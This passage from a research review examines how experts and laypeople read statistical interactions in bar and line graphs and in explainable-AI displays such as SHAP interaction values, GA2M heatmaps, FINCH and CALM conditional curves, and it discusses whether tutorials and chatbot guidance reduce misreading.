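Peebles and Ali (2015), in *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs*, attribute this to how people group what they see. People group bars that are close together, but see two points joined by a line as a single object. In their earlier experiments, non-experts did worse with line graphs than with bar graphs, and consistently ignored or failed to interpret the variable on the horizontal axis. Colour linked each line to the legend, but the end points had no equally strong link to the labels below them. Ali and Peebles (2013), in *The Effect of Gestalt Laws of Perceptual Organization*, found that a redesigned line graph significantly reduced these errors.

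Other studies have found an advantage for line graphs. In the experiment in *Data Visualization Choices Affect Pattern Detection in 2x2 Graphs*, 416 untrained people sorted bar graphs or line graphs into two categories that they had to discover. Some participants' categories depended on whether the graph contained an interaction, and others' on whether it contained a particular main effect. *Learning to Detect Patterns in 2x2 Graphs* reports that, among people who did better than chance at this kind of task, those looking for interactions were more accurate with line graphs than with bar graphs.

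The conflict probably comes from differences between the tasks. To sort the graphs, people only had to notice that two lines had different slopes, without saying what the slopes meant. Peebles and Ali's non-experts had to connect the pattern to the variables, which is closer to what the reader of an explanation has to do. This difference may also explain why interactions were easier to detect than one of the main effects in the sorting task, even though Hood and colleagues' students found interactions so hard.

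Bar graphs caused a different error in the sorting task. People looking for a main effect often judged it present only when the graph contained an interaction. *Older Adults' Pattern Detection in 2×2 Graphs* reports the same confusion among older people.

Expertise seems to remove much of the difference in how well people read bar and line graphs. Peebles and Ali asked 42 academics, all cognitive psychologists or cognitive scientists, to interpret eight graphs while thinking aloud. Half saw bar graphs and half saw line graphs. The format made no significant difference to how many main effects and interactions they identified or to how long they took.

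The type of graph affected how experts reached their interpretations. When they both named an interaction and described it, they named it before describing it 80 percent of the time with line graphs and 54 percent with bar graphs. They tended to recognise a familiar pattern at once in line graphs, while with bar graphs they more often worked out the relationship and then named it.

The experiment had only 21 people in each group, so it could have missed a moderate difference. The experts who saw bars identified more interactions, by about half a standard deviation, but this could be due to chance.

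In both formats, the experts tended to mention large effects before small ones. A reader in a hurry could therefore stop before reaching an interaction that is small compared with the main effects, as in the rent model.

### What trained researchers get wrong

Researchers who use interactions in their own work can also misread them. In *Some Things You Learn Aren't So* (1995), Rosnow and Rosenthal recall their 1989 review of articles in leading psychology journals, which found clear signs of confusion about interactions in a substantial number of cases. Typically, researchers found a statistically significant interaction, plotted the average for each group, and described the whole pattern as the interaction, even though those averages also contain the main effects.

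Rosnow and Rosenthal argue that the interaction is only what remains after subtracting the mean and the main effects. In the rent model, this remainder is +25 or −25 for each kind of flat. For two yes-or-no features with equal weights, a plot of the remainders is always X-shaped, even when the lines for the original averages never cross.

Donald Meyer objected in 1991, and others joined the dispute later. In *Formulating and Evaluating Interaction Effects*, van Wesel, Klugkist and Hoijtink (2015) attribute the disagreement to two meanings of "interaction". Statisticians use the word for what remains after subtracting the main effects, while most applied researchers mean that an effect differs between groups, so they want to look at the groups' averages.

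*Understanding Data When Interactions Are Present or Hypothesized*, a 1996 reply, warns that interpreting the remainders can lead to "nonsensical conclusions". In the rent model, for example, the remainder outside the centre falls from +25 without a balcony to −25 with one. A reader might conclude that a balcony lowers the rent there by 50, when it actually raises the rent by 50.

Rosnow and Rosenthal (1991), in *If you're Looking at the Cell Means*, agree that the averages are usually of greatest interest, but insist that researchers should not confuse them with the interaction. The two sides can also agree on the difference between differences, which is 150 − 50 = 100 from the rents and 50 − (−50) = 100 from the remainders. Rosnow and Rosenthal point out that both calculations give the same result.

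This affects what we can conclude from a survey they cite. About a third of the 551 psychological researchers surveyed gave the wrong answer to a question about interpreting interactions. The right answer was to examine the remainders, but many of those who got it wrong justified their answer by comparing effects within groups, as the critics recommend. The survey shows that researchers disagree about the term, but some of that third may have understood their data well.

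A questionnaire in *On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives clearer evidence of a mistake. It covered interactions that a change of scale can remove, which Loftus had warned about in 1978. One question showed the proportion of words that younger and older adults recalled after a short and a long delay. The proportion fell more for the younger adults, and a fictional researcher concluded that delay affected their long-term memory more than the older adults'.

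About half of the 100 participants, mostly psychology students and staff, agreed with this conclusion, even though Loftus's warning applies to it. Only four wrote in their explanations that the interaction depended on the scale. The questionnaire did not ask about scales directly, so more might have seen the problem if given a hint.

Readers may never have learned that a change of scale can remove some interactions. None of the 14 popular introductory statistics textbooks that Wagenmakers and colleagues checked mentioned it. The researchers also judged that only four of 66 significant interactions in a year's articles from *Psychology and Aging* would clearly remain after any such change.

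### From graphs of data to explanations of models

People reading a model explanation often have an easier task than Hood and colleagues' students, because software has already found the interaction and calculated its size. The students' low scores therefore don't show that people would fail to use an interaction identified in an explanation. The scores are more relevant to plots in which readers must find the interaction themselves, such as a common plot of Shapley values that has the same layout as the colour plot, with one feature on the horizontal axis and another shown by colour.

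Hood and colleagues labelled their variables only x, y and z, and familiar features could change the results in either direction. A reader who knows the rental market might notice that a balcony adds more to the rent in a central location sooner than they would notice the same pattern in unnamed variables, but they might also see this interaction when the model doesn't contain it.

The dispute over remainders also applies to SHAP interaction values, which measure what is left after subtracting other effects. A flat outside the centre with a balcony has an interaction of −25 when measured against the average flat. A reader could easily take this to mean that the balcony makes the flat cheaper. Explaining that a balcony adds 50 to the price outside the centre and 150 inside it makes that mistake less likely.

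The problem of scale also applies to model explanations, since many models add their terms in log-odds while readers think in probabilities. If trained psychologists rarely consider the scale without a prompt, other readers probably won't either.

Halford and colleagues' results are a reason to keep explanations to low orders. Their participants were academics, so other readers may reach their limit sooner, though the study did not test this. Boger and Franconeri's results depend on where the bars are, so they should apply equally to graphs of predictions and graphs of data. To show tenants what a balcony adds in each location, a designer should put the bars for flats with and without a balcony side by side.

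## How users read displays of a model's interactions

Few studies have shown people displays of a model's interactions, and most are small. In several, the researchers tested a display they had designed.

### Two-feature heatmaps

A heatmap has one feature on each axis and uses colour for the prediction. An analyst can draw one by computing the joint partial dependence for each cell of a grid of values. The rent model needs only four cells, one for each rent.

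These averages include the main effects, so the colours can vary strongly even if the two features do not interact. To find an interaction, a reader has to convert colours to numbers using the legend, subtract one cell from another in the same row, do the same in a second row, and compare the two differences. The contour plot in Hood and colleagues' experiment had this layout, and students recognised interactions in it about as often as they would have by guessing.

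In *EUCA*, Jin, Fan and colleagues (2021) showed a heatmap to laypeople. They interviewed 32 adults in the Vancouver area, aged 19 to 73, who had no technical knowledge of machine learning, data science or AI. The interviews covered four decisions that AI might help with: pricing a house, checking one's risk of diabetes, buying a self-driving car and preparing for an exam on birds. Participants looked at cards that each showed one form of explanation, then chose and ranked those they would find most useful for a given purpose, such as deciding whether to trust a prediction.

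Only a few participants could correctly interpret the heatmap, even after a researcher had walked each of them through the cards and answered questions. All the participants understood the displays that scored each feature separately, such as bar charts.

Jin and colleagues do not say how many people they meant by "a few". The cards contained placeholder content instead of a real model's output, and participants were asked to choose explanations, not to answer questions with right and wrong answers. The finding is therefore an observation from interviews and doesn't give an error rate.

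One participant, P23, did use the heatmap of age and body weight sensibly, to look up a person's risk of diabetes. But this requires reading only one cell, so P23 could have done it without noticing whether the two features interacted. P23 also said that age and blood sugar probably had "some correlation between them" and asked to see the pair if the correlation was statistically significant. Jin and colleagues do not call this remark a mistake, and P23 may have confused interaction with correlation or just used "correlation" in its everyday sense.

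Another participant, P30, complained that a curve for house size was not enough to determine a price, because a large house from 1980 could sell for much less than a house half its size built a decade ago. Jin and colleagues interpret this as a complaint that the curve leaves out interactions. However, an additive model without interactions can give the same result if the penalty for age is larger than the bonus for size. P30 needed to see the effect of age as well as size, but not necessarily an interaction between them. Designers who ask people whether they want to see interactions may therefore get requests that could be met by showing each feature's separate effect.

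### A dotted line for the main effect

Kleinau, Preim and Meuschke (2025), in *FINCH*, used a series of curves instead of a heatmap, which allowed them to show interactions among more than two features. Their tool, FINCH, is for machine-learning experts and explains one prediction at a time. Suppose a model predicts hourly bike rentals, and the user wants to understand a prediction for a winter weekend:

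1. The tool draws the average prediction for each hour of the day, using all the data.
2. The user adds the day of the week. The tool selects the rows that resemble the current case on this feature and draws a second curve from them.
3. The user adds the season, and the tool draws a third curve from rows that resemble the case on both features.

The tool selects at least the 5 percent of rows most similar to the current case, and never fewer than 50. When the case is unusual, some of these rows may not resemble it closely, so the tool also shows how the selected rows are distributed.

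An optional view separates the main effect of the newest feature from its interaction with the earlier ones. If X stands for the features added so far, Z for the new feature and y for the value on the horizontal axis, the new curve is

c + f_X(y) + a_Z + g(y)

Here c is the mean prediction, and c + f_X(y) is the previous curve. The main effect a_Z is the average prediction for rows that resemble the case on Z alone, minus c. The tool draws the sum of the first three terms as a dotted line. Because a_Z is a single number, this line is the previous curve moved up or down by the same amount everywhere. The gap between the dotted line and the new curve is the last term, g(y), which is the interaction.

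For the rent model, suppose that location is on the horizontal axis and the user adds the balcony. With independent, evenly split features, the mean is 650 and the balcony's main effect is 50:

| | Previous curve | Dotted line | New curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the centre | 525 | 575 | 550 | −25 |
| Central | 775 | 825 | 850 | +25 |

The dotted line is difficult to interpret because it shows what the average rents would be if a balcony changed them by the same amount in both places, not the rent of any actual group of flats. The user has to imagine this alternative model and judge the actual one by its distance from the dotted line. Outside the centre, the new curve is below the dotted line but above the previous curve, so the interaction is negative even though the balcony raises the rent.

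The gap becomes harder to interpret with a third feature because it then combines the new feature's pairwise interactions and any interaction among all three features.

Correlation between features can also affect the gap, because FINCH averages only over rows that exist in the data. This avoids impossible combinations such as July in winter, but it makes the averages observational. For the earlier additive rent model with correlated features, the view would therefore show the same false interaction of −75.

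Kleinau and colleagues tested FINCH with five machine-learning experts aged 32 to 45, one of whom had helped define the tool's requirements. All five knew SHAP well, and four knew partial dependence plots. The researchers first guided them through the tool's features with tasks on the bike data. The experts then worked independently on a model of diabetes risk while thinking aloud.

All five users quickly understood the curve for a subset based on one feature. Some took longer to understand subsets based on several features, but all managed with some help. The view that separates main effects from interactions was the hardest part of the tool. All five struggled with it, though three eventually felt they understood it.

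That finding is based on how three people said they felt, rather than on their scores on questions about the view. The tool as a whole scored 82 on a standard usability scale, which counts as excellent, so a tool can rate well overall even when all the users find one of its views difficult. Five people are too few to estimate how common the difficulty is. But they were experts who had just had a guided introduction, so lay readers would probably find the view at least as hard.

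Kleinau and colleagues suggest that the view may need "significant reworking or a more extensive tutorial", but they did not test either. The experts' requests included a written description of the current subset, a more precise legend, units next to the numbers and a button that explains the visible interactions.

### The surfaces of a GA2M

In FINCH, the analyst explains a finished model. With a GA2M, the analyst plots the model's own terms:

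g(expected output) = β₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first sum contains the curves, and the second contains the surfaces. g sets the scale, such as log-odds. After fitting the curves, the original algorithm adds pairs one at a time, starting with those that most reduce the remaining error. Analysts usually plot each surface as a heatmap.

A GA2M heatmap looks like a partial dependence heatmap, but its colours show a correction that the reader has to add to the two features' own curves. A reader who looks only at the heatmap can make the same mistake as with a plot of remainders, and think that a balcony outside the centre lowers the rent. The balcony's own curve rises by 100 and the heatmap value falls by 50, so the balcony actually raises the rent by 50.

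When a feature appears in several pairs, the reader has more terms to add. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) describes a GA2M of bike rentals in which the hour of the day has one curve and seven surfaces. To find how the prediction changes between 8 and 10 in the morning, a reader has to consult all eight, and the answer depends on the values of the other seven features. With the most extreme tenth of cases left out, the change on working days ranged from −430 to −257 rentals.

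### Conditional curves

A display can instead show more than one curve for a feature and state when each applies. For example, the balcony feature could have one curve for central flats and another for the rest. Regional effect methods find these conditions automatically.

The analysis starts with a separate curve for each row of the data. For the balcony, the analyst computes each flat's predicted rent without and with a balcony, then subtracts the average of the two from each. The result is −75 and +75 for central flats and −25 and +25 for the others. The average curve is −50 and +50, so every flat differs from it by 25. If the analyst then groups the flats by location, the curves within each group are identical, so none differs from its group's average. A decision tree can search for the splits that reduce these differences most.

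REPID, one of these methods, grows a separate tree for each feature. GADGET, which Herbinger and colleagues proposed in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, grows one tree for several features, so those features share regions. A shared tree can split a feature's curve unnecessarily. In the bike data, humidity hardly interacts with anything, but a shared tree would still give it separate curves for working days and days off because the hour's effect differs between them.

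Both methods explain an existing model. CALM, short for conditionally additive local model, makes predictions from conditional curves directly. Training has four steps:

1. Train an accurate reference model, by default boosted trees.
2. For each feature whose effect varies a lot, grow a tree that divides the data by the other features. The default is at most two levels, which allows up to four curves.
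3. Keep a tree only if it explains at least another 1 percent of the variance in the reference model's predictions, and add the most useful trees first.
4. Fit a curve for each remaining region to the original data.

The third step removes duplicates. In the rent model, splitting the balcony's curve by location accounts for the whole interaction, which is 3.3 percent of the variance. Splitting the location curve by balcony would do the same, so CALM keeps only one of the two splits.

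If the display keeps the two balcony curves, a tenant can see that a balcony adds 150 in the centre and 50 elsewhere. Location then has a single curve, which rises by 250, although moving to the centre actually adds 300 with a balcony and 200 without. The difference arises because the move also changes which balcony curve applies, which adds or subtracts 50. CALM marks such hidden jumps with a vertical dotted line. An arrow shows whether the true change is larger or smaller than the curve suggests, and a two-way arrow, as in this case, shows that this depends on other features. The display therefore gives the exact effect of adding a balcony but only the approximate effect of changing location.

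In the bike data, the effect of the hour has separate curves for working days and days off. At 8 a.m., the hour adds 246 rentals to the prediction on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. An additive model would average the two patterns.

Conditional curves work best when an effect switches at a threshold. In one artificial example, the signs of two features determined which curve applied to a third. With such curves, CALM explained 99 percent of the variance, compared with 71 percent for a GA2M, which can combine only two features at a time. In another example, the interaction changed gradually. CALM approximated it with four curves and explained 96 percent of the variance, compared with 97 percent for the GA2M.

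CALM was less accurate than a standard GA2M on 11 of 24 real datasets, more accurate on one and about equal on the other 12. CALM added an average of about eight curves to an additive model, while the GA2M added 14 or 15 surfaces. Each extra level in CALM's trees can double the number of curves for a feature. CALM's designers write that a reader can take in two curves at a glance but not eight, though they did not test this.

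The conditions can also change when the model is retrained. In five versions trained on overlapping parts of the data, 71 percent of features kept the same tree variables throughout. That figure includes features that never had a tree, so it may overstate how stable the displayed conditions are.

### Testing conditional curves against heatmaps

CALM's designers tested the two displays online with 25 people, ranging from novices to experts in machine learning. Participants answered multiple-choice questions about how the hour affects predicted bike rentals, first with CALM's curves and then with a GA2M's curve and heatmaps. They were correct 54 percent of the time with the conditional curves and 34 percent with the GA2M. The difference was statistically significant, but each figure is the average of only two questions:

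| Question about the hour | Conditional curves | GA2M |
|---|---|---|
| How long until the prediction falls by 50 rentals | 40 | 12 |
| The other question | 68 | 56 |
| Average | 54 | 34 |

Most of the advantage came from the first question. Only three of the 25 people answered it correctly with the GA2M, so guessing would have worked at least as well unless the question had more than eight options. Most people got it wrong even with conditional curves.

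Accuracy with the GA2M did not rise with expertise; the correlation was −0.29, which could be due to chance. The 13 people who rated themselves as advanced or expert were correct 31 percent of the time with the GA2M and 65 percent with conditional curves. The published percentages imply that the other 12 were correct about 38 percent of the time with the GA2M and 42 percent with conditional curves, a difference of one answer. The benefit of conditional curves came almost entirely from the more expert half, so the test gives little reason to expect the same benefit for lay readers.

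The design also favoured the new display in some ways. The standard instructions explained how to choose a conditional curve, read a contribution and allow for hidden jumps. Participants then practised with five questions about conditional curves for a simpler, artificial model, and got 83 percent right. The paper describes no similar practice for heatmaps.

CALM's designers acknowledge that participants always saw the GA2M display second. By then participants may have been tired, but they had also already thought about how the hour affects bike rentals, so the order could have improved or worsened the GA2M's results.

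The choice of questions also matters because both were about the effect of one feature, which CALM shows in one plot and a GA2M spreads over several. A question about which combinations of two features have the highest predictions might have favoured a heatmap. Participants also rated the conditional curves as easier to use and felt more confident with them, but the instructions and practice could have contributed to that.

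An independent test would need to randomise the order, give equal instruction for both displays and use more questions. Until then, the result is promising for readers with some expertise.

### Matrices, networks and H-statistic charts

Searches in December 2026 found no study of how well people read SHAP interaction matrices or network plots of interactions. Bar charts of H-statistics may also be untested, though this is less certain. The tests of EUCA, FINCH and CALM did not include them.

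In 2021, Tsang and colleagues wrote that interactions are often difficult to visualise and understand, and called for user studies of the methods that explain them. But software has made displays of interactions easy to produce. The package shapiq, for example, can draw interaction values as stacked bars or combine the values from many predictions in one chart.

Studies that compare displays often omit interactions. For example, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues) compared six displays, including LIME and two kinds of SHAP plot, but none of the six showed interaction values.

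*XALIGN* (Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues, 2026) combines feature scores with rules from a random forest. Its heatmap has a row for each feature and a column for each range of that feature's values. Squares show how many rules use each range, but not which conditions occur together in a rule, so the heatmap does not show interactions directly. In an evaluation with three specialists, the one without a background in explainable AI found it harder to connect the rules to the scores.

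We can only work out what a reader would need to know to use a display that hasn't been tested. To read a SHAP interaction matrix, a reader needs to know that each interaction appears as two halves and that the values are relative to a reference. Even a reader who knows both can misjudge the effect of a change. For the central flat with a balcony, measured against the average flat, the matrix shows a main effect of 50 for the balcony and an interaction of 25. A tenant might conclude that giving up the balcony would save 75. It would actually save 150, because the flat without a balcony has values of −50 and −25. The tenant would need both flats' matrices to work this out.

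A network plot has a point for each feature and a line for each interaction, usually with thicker lines for stronger interactions. It can help an analyst see which features interact with many others. But the plot for a model with 20 features can have up to 190 lines, and a line's thickness does not show how one feature changes the effect of another. A bar chart of H-statistics does not show this either, and its longest bar may not represent the largest interaction.

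A fair test would match its questions to the purpose of the display. If analysts use a network plot or bar chart to choose which pair of features to examine next, researchers could test whether they choose well. For a matrix that explains a prediction about one person, it is more important to test whether that person can tell how the prediction would change if a feature changed.

### Showing interactions or staying additive

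Given these difficulties, a designer might prefer to leave interactions out. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2018) provide the best support for this in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*. They trained a neural network on bike rentals, then explained it with simpler models trained to reproduce its predictions. One was additive, with a curve for each feature. Others were decision trees, which can represent interactions because each branch combines several conditions.

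The 50 participants were doctoral students in science and technology or college-educated people who had taken a machine-learning course. Each saw only one kind of explanation. In the main comparison, 24 people saw either five curves or a tree four levels deep:

| Result | Five curves | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two features correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five features correctly | 45% | 0% |
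| Described the morning and afternoon peaks in demand | 75% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a change in temperature | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

The curves were more useful on every measure, although some differences were small for a group of this size. But the displays differ in more than interactions. A tree spreads the effect of the hour over many branches, while a curve shows its shape directly.

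The result was different when another 14 people saw smaller explanations, with only the hour and temperature. Everyone who used a tree correctly calculated the effect of a change in temperature, compared with 14 percent of those who used curves. A tree shows a number at the end of each branch, while people using curves have to read the values off the axis. People can therefore use a display that contains an interaction if it is small enough, at least for this question.

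The additive explanation also matched the real rentals less well than the neural network did, with a typical error of 0.98 compared with 0.38. Adding surfaces for pairs of features reduced the error to 0.60, but no participant saw that version, so the study does not show whether people could have used it.

In *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018) counted some answers as successes that are true only on working days. One participant who saw the additive curves wrote that bike demand rises during the morning and evening commutes. The paper also shows that on weekends, demand is very low from 7 to 9 a.m. and peaks between 10 a.m. and 4 p.m. The participant had read the curve correctly, but someone who used it to supply bikes on a Saturday would put them out at the wrong times.

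Leaving interactions out of a display can also confuse people. LIME shows a range of values next to each feature's score. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), users were confused when these ranges differed between cases in the same class. The users said they understood once the researchers explained that the ranges depended on interactions between features, but they had not found this intuitive during the task.

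A display can also show too much. In the same study, eight people who used SHAP plots found them very confusing, and one complained of "too many bars and numbers". Those plots gave each feature a score for each class, and a display that also listed every pair of features would be much longer.

Kleinau and colleagues give two further reasons to show interactions. In one study they cite, domain experts preferred to see interactions, such as the one between systolic and diastolic blood pressure. In another, partial dependence plots of single features could be manipulated to conceal discrimination. The second reason matters most for auditors, who can't assume that a model's developers want its behaviour to be visible.

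How much an additive display leaves out depends on the data. In the tests of CALM, adding pairwise interactions to an additive model barely changed its accuracy on well-known income, reoffending and credit datasets. But it raised accuracy from 88.7 to 95.9 percent on data about customers leaving a company, and cut the typical error on the bike data from 100 to 55 rentals. An analyst can make this comparison before choosing a display. If the interactions hardly improve the predictions, additive curves are a reasonable default, though an average over all cases can hide an interaction that matters greatly to a small group.

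If pairs of features improve the predictions, the analyst doesn't have to show all of them. One participant in the EUCA study (P23) suggested the system should point out the combinations worth looking at. In the bike data, a version of CALM with at most two curves per feature used about two conditions on average and reduced the typical error from 100 to 74 rentals. That is more than half the improvement from a GA2M with ten surfaces, and the reader has only a few extra curves to learn.

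## Whether tutorials and guidance help

Kleinau and colleagues suggested a more extensive tutorial after their five experts struggled with the view that separates main effects from interactions. This makes sense only if teaching would solve the problem. Three claims are easy to confuse here: people cannot read a display, they read things into it that it does not show, and teaching prevents both.

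Researchers have to ask questions that a display answers to find out whether people can read it, and questions that it does not answer, accepting "cannot tell" as a reply, to find out whether people over-read it. They have to assign people at random to receive teaching or not to find out whether it works. The studies of graphs and displays already described show that many people struggle to read interactions. Most of the evidence about over-reading and teaching comes from studies of explanations that treat features one at a time, so it applies to interactions only indirectly.

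### Reading more than a display shows

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants considered models that predict whether a person has a high or low risk of a chronic disease. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation:

- Feature importance: a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall.
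- Decision surface: a plot of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the others stay fixed.
- Counterfactual: a sentence giving the smallest change that would reverse one person's prediction.
- The model itself: a decision tree or the equation of a logistic regression.

For each explanation, participants judged whether two statements were true, false or impossible to infer. Only one of the two could be judged true or false from the explanation. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the last column, every figure except the 39 is an estimate from the paper's regression coefficients.

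| Explanation | Statement it settles | Statement it does not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85 | 24 |
| Feature importance | 68 | 20 |
| Counterfactual | 53 | 39 |
| The model itself | 50 | 27 |

The two explanations that people understood best also misled them most, but the difference was significant only in comparison with the counterfactual, not with the model itself. The statements also differed between explanations, so some may have been more tempting than others.

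Participants chose "cannot infer" for only 1.9 of the eight statements on average, though it was the right answer for four. Judging from the figures, they chose it for about 28 percent of the statements where it was right and 19 percent of those where it was wrong, so they could barely distinguish the two kinds. Every explanation came with a short note about what it showed, but the note was evidently not enough to make people notice what information the explanation lacked.

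People also could not use their confidence to tell when they were reading too much into an explanation. With feature importance and the model itself, those who did so were significantly more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

The over-read statements were all about how important features were or the direction of their effects, not about interactions. One example was the statement that body-mass index and glucose were the most influential of the seven features.

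The decision surface shows two features together, and 85 percent is much better than the result for the heatmap in the EUCA interviews. But the statements only required people to look up a prediction, such as the one for a person whose glucose and body-mass index both rose to given values. People could do this without noticing whether the effect of glucose depended on body-mass index. Even in an additive model, it may take both increases to push someone over the threshold for high risk.

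### Assuming that features do not interact

Interviews provide more direct evidence about interactions. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) showed nine people with no training in machine learning three explanations of an applicant's credit score. One was a set of individual prediction curves, each showing how the applicant's score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same.

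All nine assumed that the trends in one applicant's curves would hold for other applicants. The paper treats this as over-generalising, but we would also expect it from people who assume that features do not interact. In the rent model, someone who assumed this and saw that a balcony adds 50 outside the centre would expect it to add 50 in the centre too.

All nine also added up changes from separate curves to work out how the applicant could reach a higher score. The paper counts this as a correct reading, but adding changes is reliable only if the features do not interact. For a flat outside the centre with no balcony, one curve shows that a central location would add 200 and another that a balcony would add 50. The sum is 250, but making both changes would add 350.

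Nine people are too few to estimate how common these assumptions are, and the interviewers did not ask about interactions. Still, the answers fit Halford's suggestion that people simplify a task with too many variables. A reader who has never considered that features might interact has no reason to look for a display that shows interactions.

### Feeling that one understands

The illusion of explanatory depth is people's tendency to think they understand something complex until they have to explain it. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik, Eiband and colleagues looked for this illusion in people who used Shapley values. A moderator guided 40 people through the study, and another 107 took part online on their own.

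The participants acted as private lenders. They saw a table of 16 loan requests with the predicted risk of default for each, and colours showed the Shapley value of each feature. After exploring the table, they wrote down how they thought the model worked, took a test on predicting its output, and then saw their results. At each stage they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. The online group also gave a rating before seeing any Shapley values.

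| Stage | With a moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions without Shapley values | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the Shapley values | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight test questions correctly and the online group 2.66, while guessing would average 1.86. Participants had overestimated their understanding, but Shapley values caused only part of this. The online group had already rated themselves 4.33 after seeing only predictions. Everyone took the test after seeing Shapley values, so the study does not show whether the values improved people's predictions.

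The low scores also do not prove that people misread the values. A feature's Shapley value includes a share of each of its interactions, so someone can read every value correctly and still mispredict a new case.

Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments are the study's only direct evidence about interactions. All six realised that features interacted, but they often over- or underestimated the effect. One became suspicious after noticing an unusually strong effect in the table. Some made up rules from a few features, such as that self-employed people in rural areas are high-risk, and overlooked another feature that mattered. Some asked for examples of interactions. These comments suggest that laypeople can tell from single-feature scores that interactions exist, but need more help to judge their size.

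Seeing the test results was the only thing that clearly lowered the online group's ratings. Most participants in both groups agreed that the procedure had helped them assess their own understanding. Chromik and colleagues did not give participants a second test, so we do not know whether the feedback also helped them understand the model.

### A chatbot that explains what a display leaves out

The best evidence that guidance can reduce over-reading is the online experiment in *Explanation Navigator*. It had 316 participants, most of whom reported limited knowledge of AI. Half saw a bar chart of Shapley values for one applicant, and the other half saw individual prediction curves. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to one of three conditions:

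1. The explanation with a brief note about what it shows.
2. The explanation with a chatbot. If a question went beyond the explanation, the chatbot said so and explained why.
3. The same, except that the chatbot then also showed a different explanation that could answer the question.

People in the chatbot conditions had to ask at least five questions about each of two sample applicants. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. They could answer four of the questions from the explanation, and the correct reply to the other six was "cannot tell from this explanation". The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

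| Explanation and type of question | Note only | Chatbot explains limits | Chatbot also shows another explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, answerable | 67.6 | 79.2 | 80.4 |
| Shapley values, unanswerable | 28.7 | 49.7 | 65.7 |
| Curves, unanswerable | 16.4 | 34.3 | 60.6 |

On the answerable questions about curves, the full chatbot raised scores by 13.4 percentage points compared with the note. For Shapley values, it cut the share of wrong answers to unanswerable questions from 71 to 34 percent. People also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to say "cannot tell" to everything. The paper does not report standardised effect sizes.

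The comparison with the note probably exaggerates the chatbots' benefit, because the chatbot groups spent about 16 minutes on the study and the others about 10. The chatbot groups were also told to find out what the explanation could and could not show, and were given suggested questions much like those in the test. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, since both groups had the same task and took about the same time. Showing another explanation added 16 points for Shapley values and 26 for curves. The test followed immediately, so the benefit may not last.

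Giving people more information seems to help less when their mistakes aren't corrected. In the earlier interviews, people saw all three explanations side by side, then used a chatbot that answered their questions without pointing out mistakes. Many kept their original misreadings. Some relied on the explanation they liked best and treated any apparent agreement with another as confirmation. Adding an interaction matrix next to a chart of Shapley values may therefore not be enough to correct how readers misread the chart.

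### Extra text and controls

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022), in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations*, tested simpler kinds of help. Their 80 participants, none of them experts in AI or insurance, advised a fictional customer about the price of her car insurance. Everyone saw a card for each feature, showing its Shapley value.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to receive additional context, the ability to explore the explanation, both or neither. The context included a text on how the system worked and how to read the cards, an insurance expert's comment on each feature, and a note that gender did not affect the price. Participants who could explore the explanation could sort the cards and look up the price for other values of a feature.

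| Version | Correct answers out of 22 | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| Exploration only | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| Context only | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| Both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Context raised the number of correct answers by 1.15, or about 0.4 standard deviations (p = 0.06). The true effect could be anywhere from zero to more than two answers. Exploration did not improve understanding. Context and exploration both made people significantly more satisfied, so satisfaction ratings alone would have suggested that both worked. The study can't isolate the effect of the instructions on reading the cards, because everyone who saw them also saw the other context.

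The controls changed only one feature at a time, so they could not have revealed an interaction. People may explore this way even when they have a choice. Panigrahi, Jinturkar and colleagues (2025), in *Interactivity x Explainability*, let 24 people edit up to six parts of a bird in a picture and watch how a mock-up explanation of an image classifier changed. In 61 of 72 trials, participants tried one edit at a time and undid it before trying the next. Half found the edits overwhelming, and one said it was "hard to reason about the combination of influences". But six used the edits to correct a misunderstanding of the original explanation. A tool for exploring interactions may therefore need to suggest which two features to change together.

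In one case, changing the design of a chart was no substitute for teaching either. A waterfall plot lines up Shapley values end to end to show that they add up to the prediction. In *Evaluating the utility of feature importance visualizations in SHAP*, Collaris, Liang and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 546 people in total and found that ordinary bar charts worked just as well, even though the experiments tested people on this property.

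### Putting interactions into words

Neither these studies nor those of EUCA, FINCH and CALM randomly assigned people to a tutorial or no tutorial for a display of interactions. Every student in Hood and colleagues' experiment read the tutorial. None of the studies tested plain-language accounts of interactions written by a language model. Other researchers may have done so.

There are reasons to expect that words could help. One of the things the experts who tried FINCH asked for was a written description. A sentence can also give the effects themselves instead of what remains after subtraction:

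- "Location and balcony have an interaction of +25."
- "A balcony adds 50 to the predicted rent outside the centre and 150 in the centre."

A tenant can use the second sentence without knowing what an interaction is. But such sentences get long when many features interact, and they can be fluent but wrong. For example, a language model might present an interaction as a correlation, or a prediction as a fact about the market.

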